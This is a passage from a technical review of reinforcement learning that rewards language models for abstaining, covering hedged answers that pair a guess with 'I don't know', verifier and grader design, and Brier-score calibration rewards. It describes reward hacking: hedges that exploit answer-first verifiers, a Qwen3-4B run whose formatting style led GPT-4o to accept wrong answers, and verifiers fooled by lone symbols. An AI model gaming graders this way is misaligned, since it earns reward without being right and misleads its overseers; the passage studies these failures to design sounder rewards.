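Mohamadi and colleagues also tested whether models abstain when the prompt merely describes the penalty. They gave 11 large models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The stated penalty had little effect. None of the models abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions, whatever the penalty. The exception was graduate-level science questions, on which GPT-4o abstained 4.9% of the time without a penalty and 20.8% of the time with a penalty of 100 points.

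In one transcript from this test, DeepSeek-V3 both abstained and answered. It had to put its final answer between two ### markers, where it could instead write "I don't know", and the penalty for a wrong answer was 5 points. The question was about two people's combined salary, and DeepSeek-V3 treated it as ambiguous. It wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response given the penalty, and put that phrase between the markers. It then continued, "But if forced to choose...", and ended with 99076.92, also between markers. The number was wrong, and Mohamadi and colleagues scored the response as wrong.

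This is a hedged dual output with the abstention first. Mohamadi and colleagues present it as a model acknowledging uncertainty and answering anyway, not as an attempt to game the grader, which is the more natural reading. The model had not been trained on this reward, but its response shows that a hedge can arise from ordinary deliberation even when the prompt asks for a single final answer. Their grader evidently took the number as the final answer. A verifier that checked the answer first and used the abstention as a fallback would have given the response 0 instead of −5. If a model produced such responses during training, GRPO would reinforce that difference.

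### Little room and no extra reward

Strict answer formats probably explain much of the lack of reported combined answers. When a medical question requires a single letter in a box, and "I don't know" is option E, the model can't choose both B and E. The mathematics runs allow longer answers, but Mohamadi and colleagues require a very close match to the reference answer. Between 10% and 21% of the apparent wrong answers differed from the reference only in notation, such as using a different LaTeX command for the same fraction. A box containing "42, or I don't know" would be very unlikely to be marked correct under that rule.

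If the verifier reads only the answer slot, an "I don't know" outside it doesn't change the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Whether training rewards a hedge therefore depends on whether the format has room for one and whether the verifier gives credit for it. In most of these runs, the verifier seems to give none.

Some runs also discouraged unusual layouts before the abstention reward began. Mohamadi and colleagues gave their mathematics and medical models a short warm-up in which a format error earned −1 and a wrong answer 0. In the medical warm-up, the share of correctly formatted responses rose from 57.7% to 97.7%, but almost entirely because responses stopped running past the length limit. If double answers counted as format errors, the warm-up would have discouraged a model that sometimes wrote them from doing so before abstaining earned any reward.

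With a looser verifier, the model would have had an incentive to hedge on these questions, but we can't tell from these runs how it would have responded. On 154 of the mathematics problems, the model trained with λ = 1 abstained in at least half of its attempts. The model trained without a penalty got 33.6% of its attempts at those problems right and 65.1% wrong. At λ = 1, its answers would have received an average reward of about −0.32, compared with 0 for abstaining. If the same answers had been combined with "I don't know" and graded by an answer-first verifier, their average reward would have been about 0.34.

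This explanation fits Wei and colleagues' runs less well, because answers to factual questions leave more room for qualification. *TIAR* also grades text without a fixed slot, but its abstention-first order removes the extra reward in another way.

### A group needs both kinds of response

Models may also hedge too rarely for training to affect the behavior. *Honesty Is a Race* works out how this depends on the mixture of responses in a group. It analyzes how strongly a group pushes the model between answering and abstaining, which it calls verdicts.

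Suppose a model writes n responses to a question, of which k abstain and the rest answer. An abstention earns a, and an answer earns V = p − (1 − p)λ on average. The group's average reward is then (ka + (n − k)V)/n. Subtracting it gives the average advantage of each verdict, without division by the standard deviation:

- **Each abstention:** (n − k)/n × (a − V)
- **Each answer:** k/n × (V − a)

If the reward for abstaining is a = 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 1, a model that is 90% likely to be right has an expected reward of V = 0.8 for answering. In a group of eight responses with two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of −0.45 and each answer has an average advantage of +0.15, so training pushes the model towards answering.

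If all eight responses are answers, k is zero and so is the average advantage of an answer, because advantages within a group always add up to zero. Training still favours the right answers over the wrong ones, but the group has no net effect on how often the model answers. The same is true of a group in which every response abstains. The difference between a and V, however large, can affect how often the model answers only if the group contains both answers and abstentions.

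Averaged over many groups, the push towards answering is

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (V − a),

where h is the chance that the model answers. For a group of eight, the factor in front of V − a is 1.75 when the model answers half the time and only 0.07 when it answers 99% of the time. The better-paid verdict gets about 25 times less support when it is that rare, or when the worse-paid one is.

In Wei and colleagues' runs, the share of abstentions rose over training in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one right answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80 under the heaviest penalty, which left no samples that could have led the model back to answering.

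The same formula applies if one "verdict" is to hedge and the other is to do anything else. In the running example, a hedge earns 0.68 and the alternatives earn 0.2. When 1% of responses are hedges, the push towards hedging is about 0.03, compared with 0.84 when half of them are. Hedging would therefore spread slowly at first and faster as it became more common, and a short run might end before the change became visible.

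Attaching "I don't know" to answers might also spread from one question to another. For a logic task, *Honesty Is a Race* measured how far an update on one class of question moves the model's verdict on another. Before reinforcement learning, the effect across classes was about as large as the effect within a class, as though the model had a general leaning towards one verdict. Hedging could be a general leaning too. But the result may not apply to hedges, because the fine-tuned models began each answer with their verdict, while a hedge may appear only at the end, and the analysis excludes responses that give neither verdict.

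The best evidence on rarity comes from Granite on open-ended mathematics. After reinforcement learning alone, with a = −0.25, it answered 66.0% of problems correctly and 34.0% wrongly, and abstained on 0.0%. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, because the untrained model produced "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. The untrained model abstained on 0.03% of problems when the prompt allowed it. If each of the roughly 8,000 training questions came up once, with eight responses each, only about 19 groups would have contained an abstention.

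Exploration may be only part of the explanation. With a = −0.25 and a penalty of 1, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 37.5%, so the reward favoured answering on most problems anyway. The test set had only about 100 problems, so a true abstention rate of up to about 3% could easily have been measured as zero. On medical questions, the same model with the same reward abstained on 7.0%, hardly more than the 6.6% before training.

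A second experiment supports the explanation, however. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on medical questions, 30% of which had "I don't know" as the target answer regardless of what the model knew. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, this version abstained on 39% of problems. The reward for abstaining was a = −0.5, lower than the one under which the original model never abstained. The model's behavior before reinforcement learning mattered more here than the size of the reward.

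The relevant rate for hedges is still unknown. They might be rarer than plain abstentions, because the prompt asks for either an answer or an abstention. The DeepSeek-V3 transcript shows that at least one model produces hedges. Fine-tuning a model to abstain, as Jha and colleagues and *Abstain-R1* did, makes the abstention phrase more common but pairs it with clean examples, so it could raise or lower the rate of hedging.

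### What the results tables can hide

The published results might not reveal whether a model hedged. In *TIAR*, the numbers of correct, wrong and abstaining responses must add up to the size of the group, so a hedged response has to be counted in one of those categories, where it can't be distinguished from the others. The tables from Jha and colleagues and from Wei and colleagues use the same three categories.

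They can still rule out the extreme case in which a model learned to attach "I don't know" to every answer and an answer-first verifier graded both the training and the test. All the model's right guesses would then count as correct and all its wrong ones as abstentions, so its accuracy would match that of a model that always answers, and its error rate would be zero. The first column of figures below gives the accuracy of a model that almost always answers: a run without a penalty for Mohamadi and colleagues, the untrained model for Jha and colleagues, and a run with a two-valued reward for Wei and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

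| Run | Correct when almost always answering | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues, mathematics, λ = 1 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Same, λ = 10 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 |
| Same project, medical, λ = 1 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite, medical, a = 0 | 46.8 | 15.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 |
| Same, Qwen, a = 0.3 | 67.5 | 48.0 | 41.0 | 10.3 |
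| Wei and colleagues, Llama, CRAG with documents | 60.3 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |

No row fits the pattern of combining answers with "I don't know". In most rows accuracy fell a long way, so the models were withholding answers they would often have got right. Every model also still made errors that would have counted as abstentions if it had hedged every answer. *Honesty Is a Race* offers an even clearer case, since under its heaviest penalty the model gave up on problems it had always solved before.

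The first row comes closest, with almost no loss of accuracy. A model would also lose little accuracy if it abstained mainly on problems it would get wrong, and the 154 problems discussed above suggest that this model abstained that way. But these figures would look much the same if one response in a hundred had been a hedge. They also can't show whether the verifier counted any hedges as plain abstentions, although such hedges would have gained nothing from the added guess.

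Mohamadi and colleagues list format errors separately for their mathematics runs, which gives limited evidence about dual outputs. Malformed responses were 1.59% of the total without a penalty and at most 0.21% with one. If their parser rejected dual outputs, hardly any remained by the end of training. If it accepted them as answers or abstentions, the format error rate doesn't measure how common they were.

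One line of results from Jha and colleagues adds up to 104%. On mathematics questions with a = −0.70, a version of Granite that they had fine-tuned to abstain on questions it got wrong was 28.0% correct, 58.0% wrong and 18.0% abstaining. A typing error is much the likelier explanation, since the neighbouring results add up to 100%, but the figures alone can't rule out that some responses were counted as both answers and abstentions.

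Individual responses could show whether a model combined an answer with "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues sorted 44 abstentions from the logic-puzzle runs by the reason the model gave. The stated reason was time or effort in 59%, the difficulty of the puzzle in 23%, a contradiction the model had run into in 14%, and the number of cases to check in 5%. The researchers did not report how many of the 44 also contained a proposed solution.

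## Do language-model graders handle hedged answers better?

In principle, language-model graders handle hedged answers better because they read the whole response. Their verdicts don't have to depend on which box holds the answer or on the exact wording of "I don't know". The best-known grading prompts treat most hedged dual outputs as ordinary answers, which removes the advantage of hedging. In training, however, models have learned to write wrong answers that such graders accept, so a grader may not apply the rule in its prompt.

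### The SimpleQA rules

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA along with a prompt that turns a ChatGPT model into its grader. The grader sees the question, the reference answer and the response, and chooses one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
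- **Incorrect:** something in the response contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedged it.
- **Not attempted:** the response does not give the full reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

The prompt allows hedging in a correct answer and illustrates the rules with a question about the names of Barack Obama's daughters. A response that names Malia and Sasha but adds that the model isn't sure counts as correct. A response that offers three different pairs of names counts as incorrect, even though one pair is right. A response that admits to not knowing the names but states that Obama has three children also counts as incorrect, so admitting ignorance doesn't excuse a false statement.

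These grades can be used directly as a ternary reward. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a score of 1 for correct, 0 for not attempted and a chosen penalty for incorrect. They read 100 responses of each grade and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned-up version of the test, also revised the grading prompt. To find weak points in the original prompt, the researchers used it to grade each response ten times, at a setting that makes the grader's output more random, and then read the responses on which the grades disagreed most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the patterns that recurred. For example, one model was asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, and it replied that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there for a very long time.

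The revised prompt allows a response to mention several candidates if it "eventually commits to a single candidate answer", which the grader then judges. A response that never commits counts as not attempted, whereas under the original prompt it would have counted as incorrect. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that giving several guesses brings no benefit.

With a ternary reward, this change raises the reward for an uncommitted list from −λ to a, the same as for "I don't know". Listing then earns the same as abstaining if the grader never makes a mistake, but more on average if the grader occasionally accepts a list that contains the right answer. Under the original prompt, those occasional acceptances would also have to make up for the penalty on all the other lists.

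### Applying the rules to dual outputs

The table applies both prompts to the four forms of dual output and to three related responses. Each cell gives the grade when 42 is correct, then the grade when neither 42 nor 43 is correct. The grades come from reading the prompts, not from running a grader.

| Response | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 42. I don't know." | correct / incorrect | probably correct / incorrect |
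| "I don't know. The answer is 42." | correct / incorrect | correct / incorrect |
| `\boxed{42, or I don't know}` | probably correct / incorrect | unclear |
| "I don't know how to solve this." followed by `\boxed{42}` | correct / incorrect | correct / incorrect |
| "42 or 43" | incorrect / incorrect | not attempted / not attempted |
| "42 or 43, most likely 42" | probably incorrect / incorrect | correct / incorrect |
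| "Around 42" | probably correct / not attempted | probably correct / not attempted |

In most of the first four rows, a hedge gets the same grade as a plain answer, so it earns 1 or −λ, and adding "I don't know" doesn't raise the reward. The order of the two parts shouldn't matter, since under both prompts the grader should consider only meaning. The revised prompt is harder to apply when the abstention comes last or shares a slot with the answer, because it isn't obvious that the model has committed to 42. But it keeps the example in which a model names both daughters and then expresses doubt, which suggests that the answer still counts when "I don't know" follows it.

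The last row shows a gap in both prompts. In their example about a paper's citation count, the reference is 120k. "100k" is graded incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Neither prompt gives a grade for "around 120k", but it seems to be correct under the rule that allows hedging. If so, adding "around" earns the full reward when the number is right and the abstention reward when it is wrong, just as adding "I don't know" does with an answer-first verifier. In the running example, with a 60% chance of being right, a = 0.2 and λ = 1, the average reward would rise from 0.20 to 0.68. About 15% of the answers in SimpleQA are numbers.

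Other grading prompts are much looser. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a GPT-4o judge instructed to mark a response correct if any part of it agreed with the reference. Both "42 or 43" and the medical model's boxes full of diagnoses could pass under that rule. The judge agreed with two human raters on 90.2% and 86.0% of 235 responses, but the raters applied the same criteria, so this agreement doesn't show that the criteria were strict enough. The study used the judge only for evaluation, so no model was trained on its verdicts.

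The share of responses graded "not attempted" also depends heavily on how the question is asked. Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified* with Google's grading prompt. In August 2026 it began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions without this instruction. An abstention rate from such a grader therefore reflects a model's willingness to guess as well as its knowledge.

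### Which grading mistakes would favour hedging

A grader doesn't have to follow its prompt perfectly to deter hedging, but its mistakes must not lean the wrong way. Suppose it treats a hedge as an ordinary answer, with two exceptions. It excuses a wrong hedged guess as "not attempted" with probability e, and it downgrades a right one to "not attempted" with probability f. Compared with answering plainly, hedging then gains

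e(1 − p)(a + λ) − f p(1 − a).

In the running example, the gain from hedging is 0.48(e − f), so hedging raises the expected reward if the grader excuses wrong guesses (e) more often than it downgrades right ones (f). The two kinds of mistake always carry equal weight when answering and abstaining are worth the same. When the model is 90% likely to be right, the gain is 0.12e − 0.72f, so the grader would have to excuse wrong guesses more than six times as often as it downgrades right ones.

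A grader that sees the reference answer could easily be lenient. If a response contains both the right number and "I don't know", the inclusion rule clearly supports marking it correct. If the number is wrong, either the rule about contradictions or the example in which "I don't know" counts as not attempted could apply. Nobody appears to have measured e or f for these prompts. The two disagreements in 300 responses are not conclusive, since few of those responses may have been hedges.

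### A model that learned a style its grader liked

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a more basic problem with the SimpleQA prompt, which emerged by accident during training in a project on teaching models to abstain. The project combined rewards for mathematics, question answering and abstention. For question answering, GPT-4o graded answers to HotpotQA questions with the SimpleQA prompt. A correct answer earned 1, and an incorrect or "not attempted" answer earned 0.

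The 16 runs covered four models and four reward mixtures, and one went wrong. That run trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, using GRPO. Its scores hardly changed for about 400 steps. Then the share of its answers that GPT-4o graded correct on SimpleQA, which was not part of the training, rose from about 5% to about 95%.

At the end of training, Su searched the responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its significant words. GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained a match, so about 40 of the 47 accepted responses seem to have been wrong. Before training, GPT-4o had accepted 5.3% of responses, and 8.0% had contained a match, so the model had not learned more facts. The training curves peak far above 31.3%, and the post doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are far above the model's real accuracy.

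GPT-4o graded consistently, so random grading errors don't explain the result. When it graded the same responses five times, it accepted 33.1% on average and gave 95% to 97% of responses the same grade every time. Regrading with the same model would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The trained model had adopted a style of longer responses with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 55% of its responses included an invented "Key context" section. To test whether the style itself affected the grade, Su had GPT-4o and GPT-5 add structure to existing responses without changing the answers. GPT-4o then graded them again. The figures are the percentages judged correct.

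| Model | Test | Original responses | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's scores by 7 to 15 points in every case. The trained model's scores rose only slightly or fell in three of four cases. This fits the explanation that it had already learned a style that suited the grader, but its 10-point gain on SimpleQA does not. The test would be more convincing if the post reported how many reformatted responses contained the reference answer, because a stronger model might correct an answer while rewriting it.

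GPT-4o accepted wrong answers even though the exploited prompt has an explicit rule against contradicting the reference. It might apply the rules on hedging just as unreliably, particularly if the "I don't know" appears in a long, well-organised response.

Su then replaced the grader's prompt with a five-line version that has it judge only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. The new grader replies "correct" or "incorrect", with no random sampling, and many later runs have shown no reward hacking. This is encouraging but not a controlled comparison. The original grader failed in only one of 16 runs, and at that rate another 16 runs would all go well about 36% of the time without any change to the grader. A shorter prompt is also not always safer, since the medical model gave vaguer and more grouped answers after researchers simplified its judge's instructions.

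The new prompt also has no grade for abstaining, so a designer who wants to reward honest abstention on the same questions would again need a separate check.

### Graders that score well before training

A grader's accuracy on existing responses is a poor predictor of how reliable it will be in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers for mathematics. The three rule-based verifiers it tested were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers because of differences in form.

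To recover those answers, the researchers built a hybrid grader. Math-Verify's rules judge each response first, and a language model judges only those the rules reject. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests after training with a small DeepSeek model as the second grader, compared with 55.0% after training with the rules alone.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. It became more accurate on a fixed set of responses, but training with it gave worse results. To find out why, they drew 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the responses as an independent reference. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell. Most of the responses that exploited the verifier were either a single character such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text.

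The researchers also tested verifiers directly on 471 problems, each paired with wrong answers designed to pass as correct. The table gives precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers accepted) on responses that the rules had rejected. The two columns before the training result show how often two kinds of attack succeeded.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Lone symbols accepted | Misleading openings accepted | Exploited in training |
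|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 21.7% | not seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 35.0% | after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% | not seen |

The untuned verifier accepted a lone symbol almost a quarter of the time, yet the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was not capable enough to find the weakness, so a stronger one might. Unlike the other two verifiers, xVerify gives its verdict directly, without first writing out reasoning that a misleading response could influence. In a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

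None of the attacks in the main results combined an answer with "I don't know". The hybrid design would still affect such responses, because the language model checks anything the rules reject. A hedge therefore earns full reward if either verifier accepts it. For example, Math-Verify might reject `\boxed{42, or I don't know}` and the language model might then accept it.

This study uses GPT-4o as a trusted reference, whereas in Su's study the model in training exploited GPT-4o as its grader. The two findings are compatible because here GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary mathematics answers, and its verdicts were never used to reward the model in training. But a second grader is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In Su's run, a simple search for the reference answer revealed the exploit, which another GPT-4o verdict would have missed.

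### Criteria with two parts

SimpleQA counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Language-model graders often check only one condition of a rule like this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended medical and science questions, and a language model checked each response against a list of weighted criteria. Afterwards, a panel of three stronger models checked the same criteria.

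The researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, so a better grader greatly reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

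Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 such mistakes by cause. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the grader accepted a response that met only one. In another 17.9%, the grader credited a claim that the response never stated. The proportions were nearly the same for both graders. A SimpleQA-style grader that made the first kind of mistake would credit a list of guesses for containing the reference answer, even though the other guesses contradicted it. It might also credit a number regardless of the "I don't know" next to it, although that would do no harm under SimpleQA's rules.

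Grading criteria can also encourage models to add content to their answers. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. They point out that a model can satisfy some criteria by appending standard disclaimers. If a rubric gave points for acknowledging uncertainty as well as for the right answer, adding "I don't know" would raise the score even when the model was certain, as with the added rewards described earlier.

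Even a strong grader couldn't correct for this imbalance. On medical questions, three judge models using the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judge models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

### Recording the answer and the abstention separately

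A grader can record separately whether a response abstains and whether it attempts an answer, instead of choosing one of three grades. A dual output gets a yes to both, so a designer can at least count such responses.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, used a grader of this kind to study how models abstain. They steered each model by adding a fixed vector, associated with unanswerable questions, to its internal activations as it generated a response. The questions they posed were answerable, and the model had answered them without steering. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses without seeing a reference answer, so its judgment of whether a model had abstained couldn't depend on whether the answer was right.

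Each row of the table covers 300 questions and gives results as percentages of responses. Rows don't add up to 100 because some responses were unusable. The random rows show the effect of an equally strong push in an arbitrary direction.

| Model | Steering | Abstained only | Abstained and answered | Answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | towards abstention | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| | random | 2 | 1 | 96 |
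| Qwen 3.5 | towards abstention | 28 | 60 | 7 |
| | random | 2 | 2 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 | towards abstention | 83 | 13 | 4 |
| | random | 6 | 4 | 89 |

Qwen 3.5's overall abstention rate, 88%, is similar to the other models', but judging abstaining and answering separately shows that it usually gave an answer as well. However, 173 of its 180 mixed responses were rejections of the question's premise, not hedged answers. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, it replied that the answer was no one and that the question rested on a false premise. That response is confidently wrong, because the right answer is Cleopatra. A scheme that gave a reward of a to every response marked as abstaining would still reward it.

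The random rows give a rough idea of how often mixed responses occur when nothing encourages them. The rate was 1% to 4% across the five models that Lim and colleagues tested. That is at least about as high as the larger of the two starting rates used earlier to estimate how many GRPO groups would contain a hedge. But some of these responses may also be premise rejections, the prompts didn't offer a reward for abstaining, and even a random push may change how a model writes. On unanswerable questions where the models had abstained without steering, random steering produced mixed responses 12% to 43% of the time. Training on many unanswerable questions could therefore produce far more mixed responses for a reward to act on.

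The grader agreed with human annotators about abstention on 89% of 200 responses, although it sometimes mistook direct answers for abstentions and missed premise rejections as short as "no". The validation didn't cover its judgments of whether a response attempted an answer.

A grader can do much worse at recognising abstention. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports, including ten questions whose answers are not in the reports. A judge based on Google's Gemma 4 scored each response and recorded whether the system had correctly declined to answer. Its record matched human reviewers' verdicts in only 45 of 80 cases. A rule that looked for a fixed refusal phrase in a response shorter than 400 characters matched them in 67.

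This result doesn't show that keyword rules are better in general. Elsewhere, phrase matching has mistaken many mixed responses for abstentions. The rule had an easy task here because one of the two systems had been told which sentence to use when refusing and refused cleanly on all ten unanswerable questions, while the other never refused cleanly. The judge's question may also have been ambiguous, since one human reviewer first thought the equivalent item was about whether a refusal would be appropriate, not whether the system had refused.

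The second system, a pipeline of five language-model agents, hedged on seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions in each run. When asked for Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, it acknowledged that the reports didn't give the figure, then gave subsidy figures for ordinary buses from 2019 and 2020. Khoeurn and colleagues point out that the pipeline appears to decline correctly if such hedges count as abstentions, but to answer with confidence if they count as answers. They therefore coded refusals, hedges and answers separately, though no human checked how their rule distinguished hedges from answers.

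## Should every hedged answer be penalised?

A verifier probably should not penalise every hedged answer. It should stop a response from earning the reward for abstaining if the response also gives an answer, but it only needs to grade that response as an ordinary answer to do so. Deducting further points for admitting doubt would teach a model to hide which of its answers are guesses. Some researchers instead ask the model to state its doubt as a number and then score that number.

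### The case for a penalty

Suppose a nurse asks for a drug's maximum daily dose, which is 20 mg, and the model replies, "40 mg. I don't know." A nurse in a hurry will use the 40 mg, and the added "I don't know" does not make the patient any safer. An abstention earns a reward because it withholds an answer that might be wrong. This response states the answer anyway, yet an answer-first verifier would give it the same reward as an honest "I don't know", which would have led the nurse to look up the dose.

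Hedges would be useful if they helped the nurse decide which answers to check, but when hedging earns reward, training encourages the model to hedge on nearly every answer.

Even ordinary hedging is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged in only a quarter of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so hedging did carry some information. But given one right and one wrong answer, a reader going by hedging alone would pick out the wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

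All this supports giving a wrong hedged answer the full penalty of −λ, but it doesn't support reducing the reward for a correct one unless the task required a clear choice between answering and abstaining.

### Why a marked guess can be better than silence

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) describes a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, symptoms that fit both appendicitis and a kidney stone. A doctor told "probably appendicitis, possibly a kidney stone" can order a blood count and a urine test to find out which it is. "I don't know" gives the doctor nothing to test for, and "appendicitis" alone might lead the doctor to skip the urine test.

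Readers also differ in how sure they need to be before they use an answer. One might use any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, while another, for whom errors are harmful, needs 90%. "42, and I am 60% sure" lets the first reader use the answer and the second ignore it. A plain "42" could mislead the second reader, and a plain "I don't know" deprives the first of a useful guess.

"The answer is 42. I don't know." doesn't help a reader, because it gives no idea how likely 42 is to be right. Hedges are worth protecting when they give some information about the chance of error. A verifier can't check this by searching a single response for particular words, because a 60% guess turns out either right or wrong. But it can use a scoring rule that gives accurate statements of doubt the highest average score.

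### Scoring the stated confidence

Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the Brier penalty is (q − outcome)². If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. The model therefore minimises its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

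Some penalties that look sensible are not lowest when the model reports its true chance of being right. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 60% likely to be right then has an average penalty of 0.6 − 0.2q, which is smallest at q = 1, so training would teach it to claim certainty.

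Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward of 1 or 0 for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
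| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The top row scores the same as an abstention under a ternary reward with a = 0, and the bottom row scores the same as a plain answer with λ = 1. The honest hedge in the middle scores higher than either. Unlike the hack, it doesn't escape the penalty for a wrong guess. The model has to commit to a confidence without knowing whether its answer is right, and a higher confidence increases both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

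### Results with the Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model had to write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence in separate tags. The table compares this training method with others. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 0 is ideal. The last two columns show averages over six tests that were not part of the training.

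| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model, with a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Correctness reward and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

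The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy barely changed (72.9% and 72.7%), though the second-model approach also reached 0.10.

The comparison with the abstention reward is not entirely fair, because that reward didn't train the model to state its confidence, and the researchers told the model not to abstain in this test. The comparison still shows that a model can learn when to abstain without learning to say how sure it is. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, so the stated percentages are not accurate enough to take literally on those tests.

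### A response that is an answer for some readers and an abstention for others

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward from the ternary one. Suppose each reader has a threshold t, the confidence below which they would rather not have an answer. If the model's stated confidence q is at least t, the response counts as an answer and earns 1 or −1. If q is lower, it counts as an abstention and earns 2t − 1. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

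- **2q − q²** if the answer is right
- **−q²** if the answer is wrong

These are the same values as in the RLCR table above. The derivation also shows how to classify a hedged response. "42, 60% sure" is an answer for every reader with a threshold up to 60% and an abstention for every stricter reader. The stated confidence determines the classification, whereas an answer-first verifier classifies the response by whether 42 is correct.

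Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves, on a logarithmic scale, when the model withholds answers below a confidence threshold, and averaged the improvement over all thresholds. Their 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.806, compared with 0.207 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which they had only prompted for its confidence.

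If the logarithms are natural, the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers rose by a factor of about 2.2 and GPT-5's by about 1.2. But GPT-5 started far ahead, with 68.0% of the problems right against 38.5%. That works out to a final ratio of about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one for GPT-5, and about 1.4 for the small model. The training made the small model better at recognising its own errors, but its answers were still less reliable than GPT-5's.

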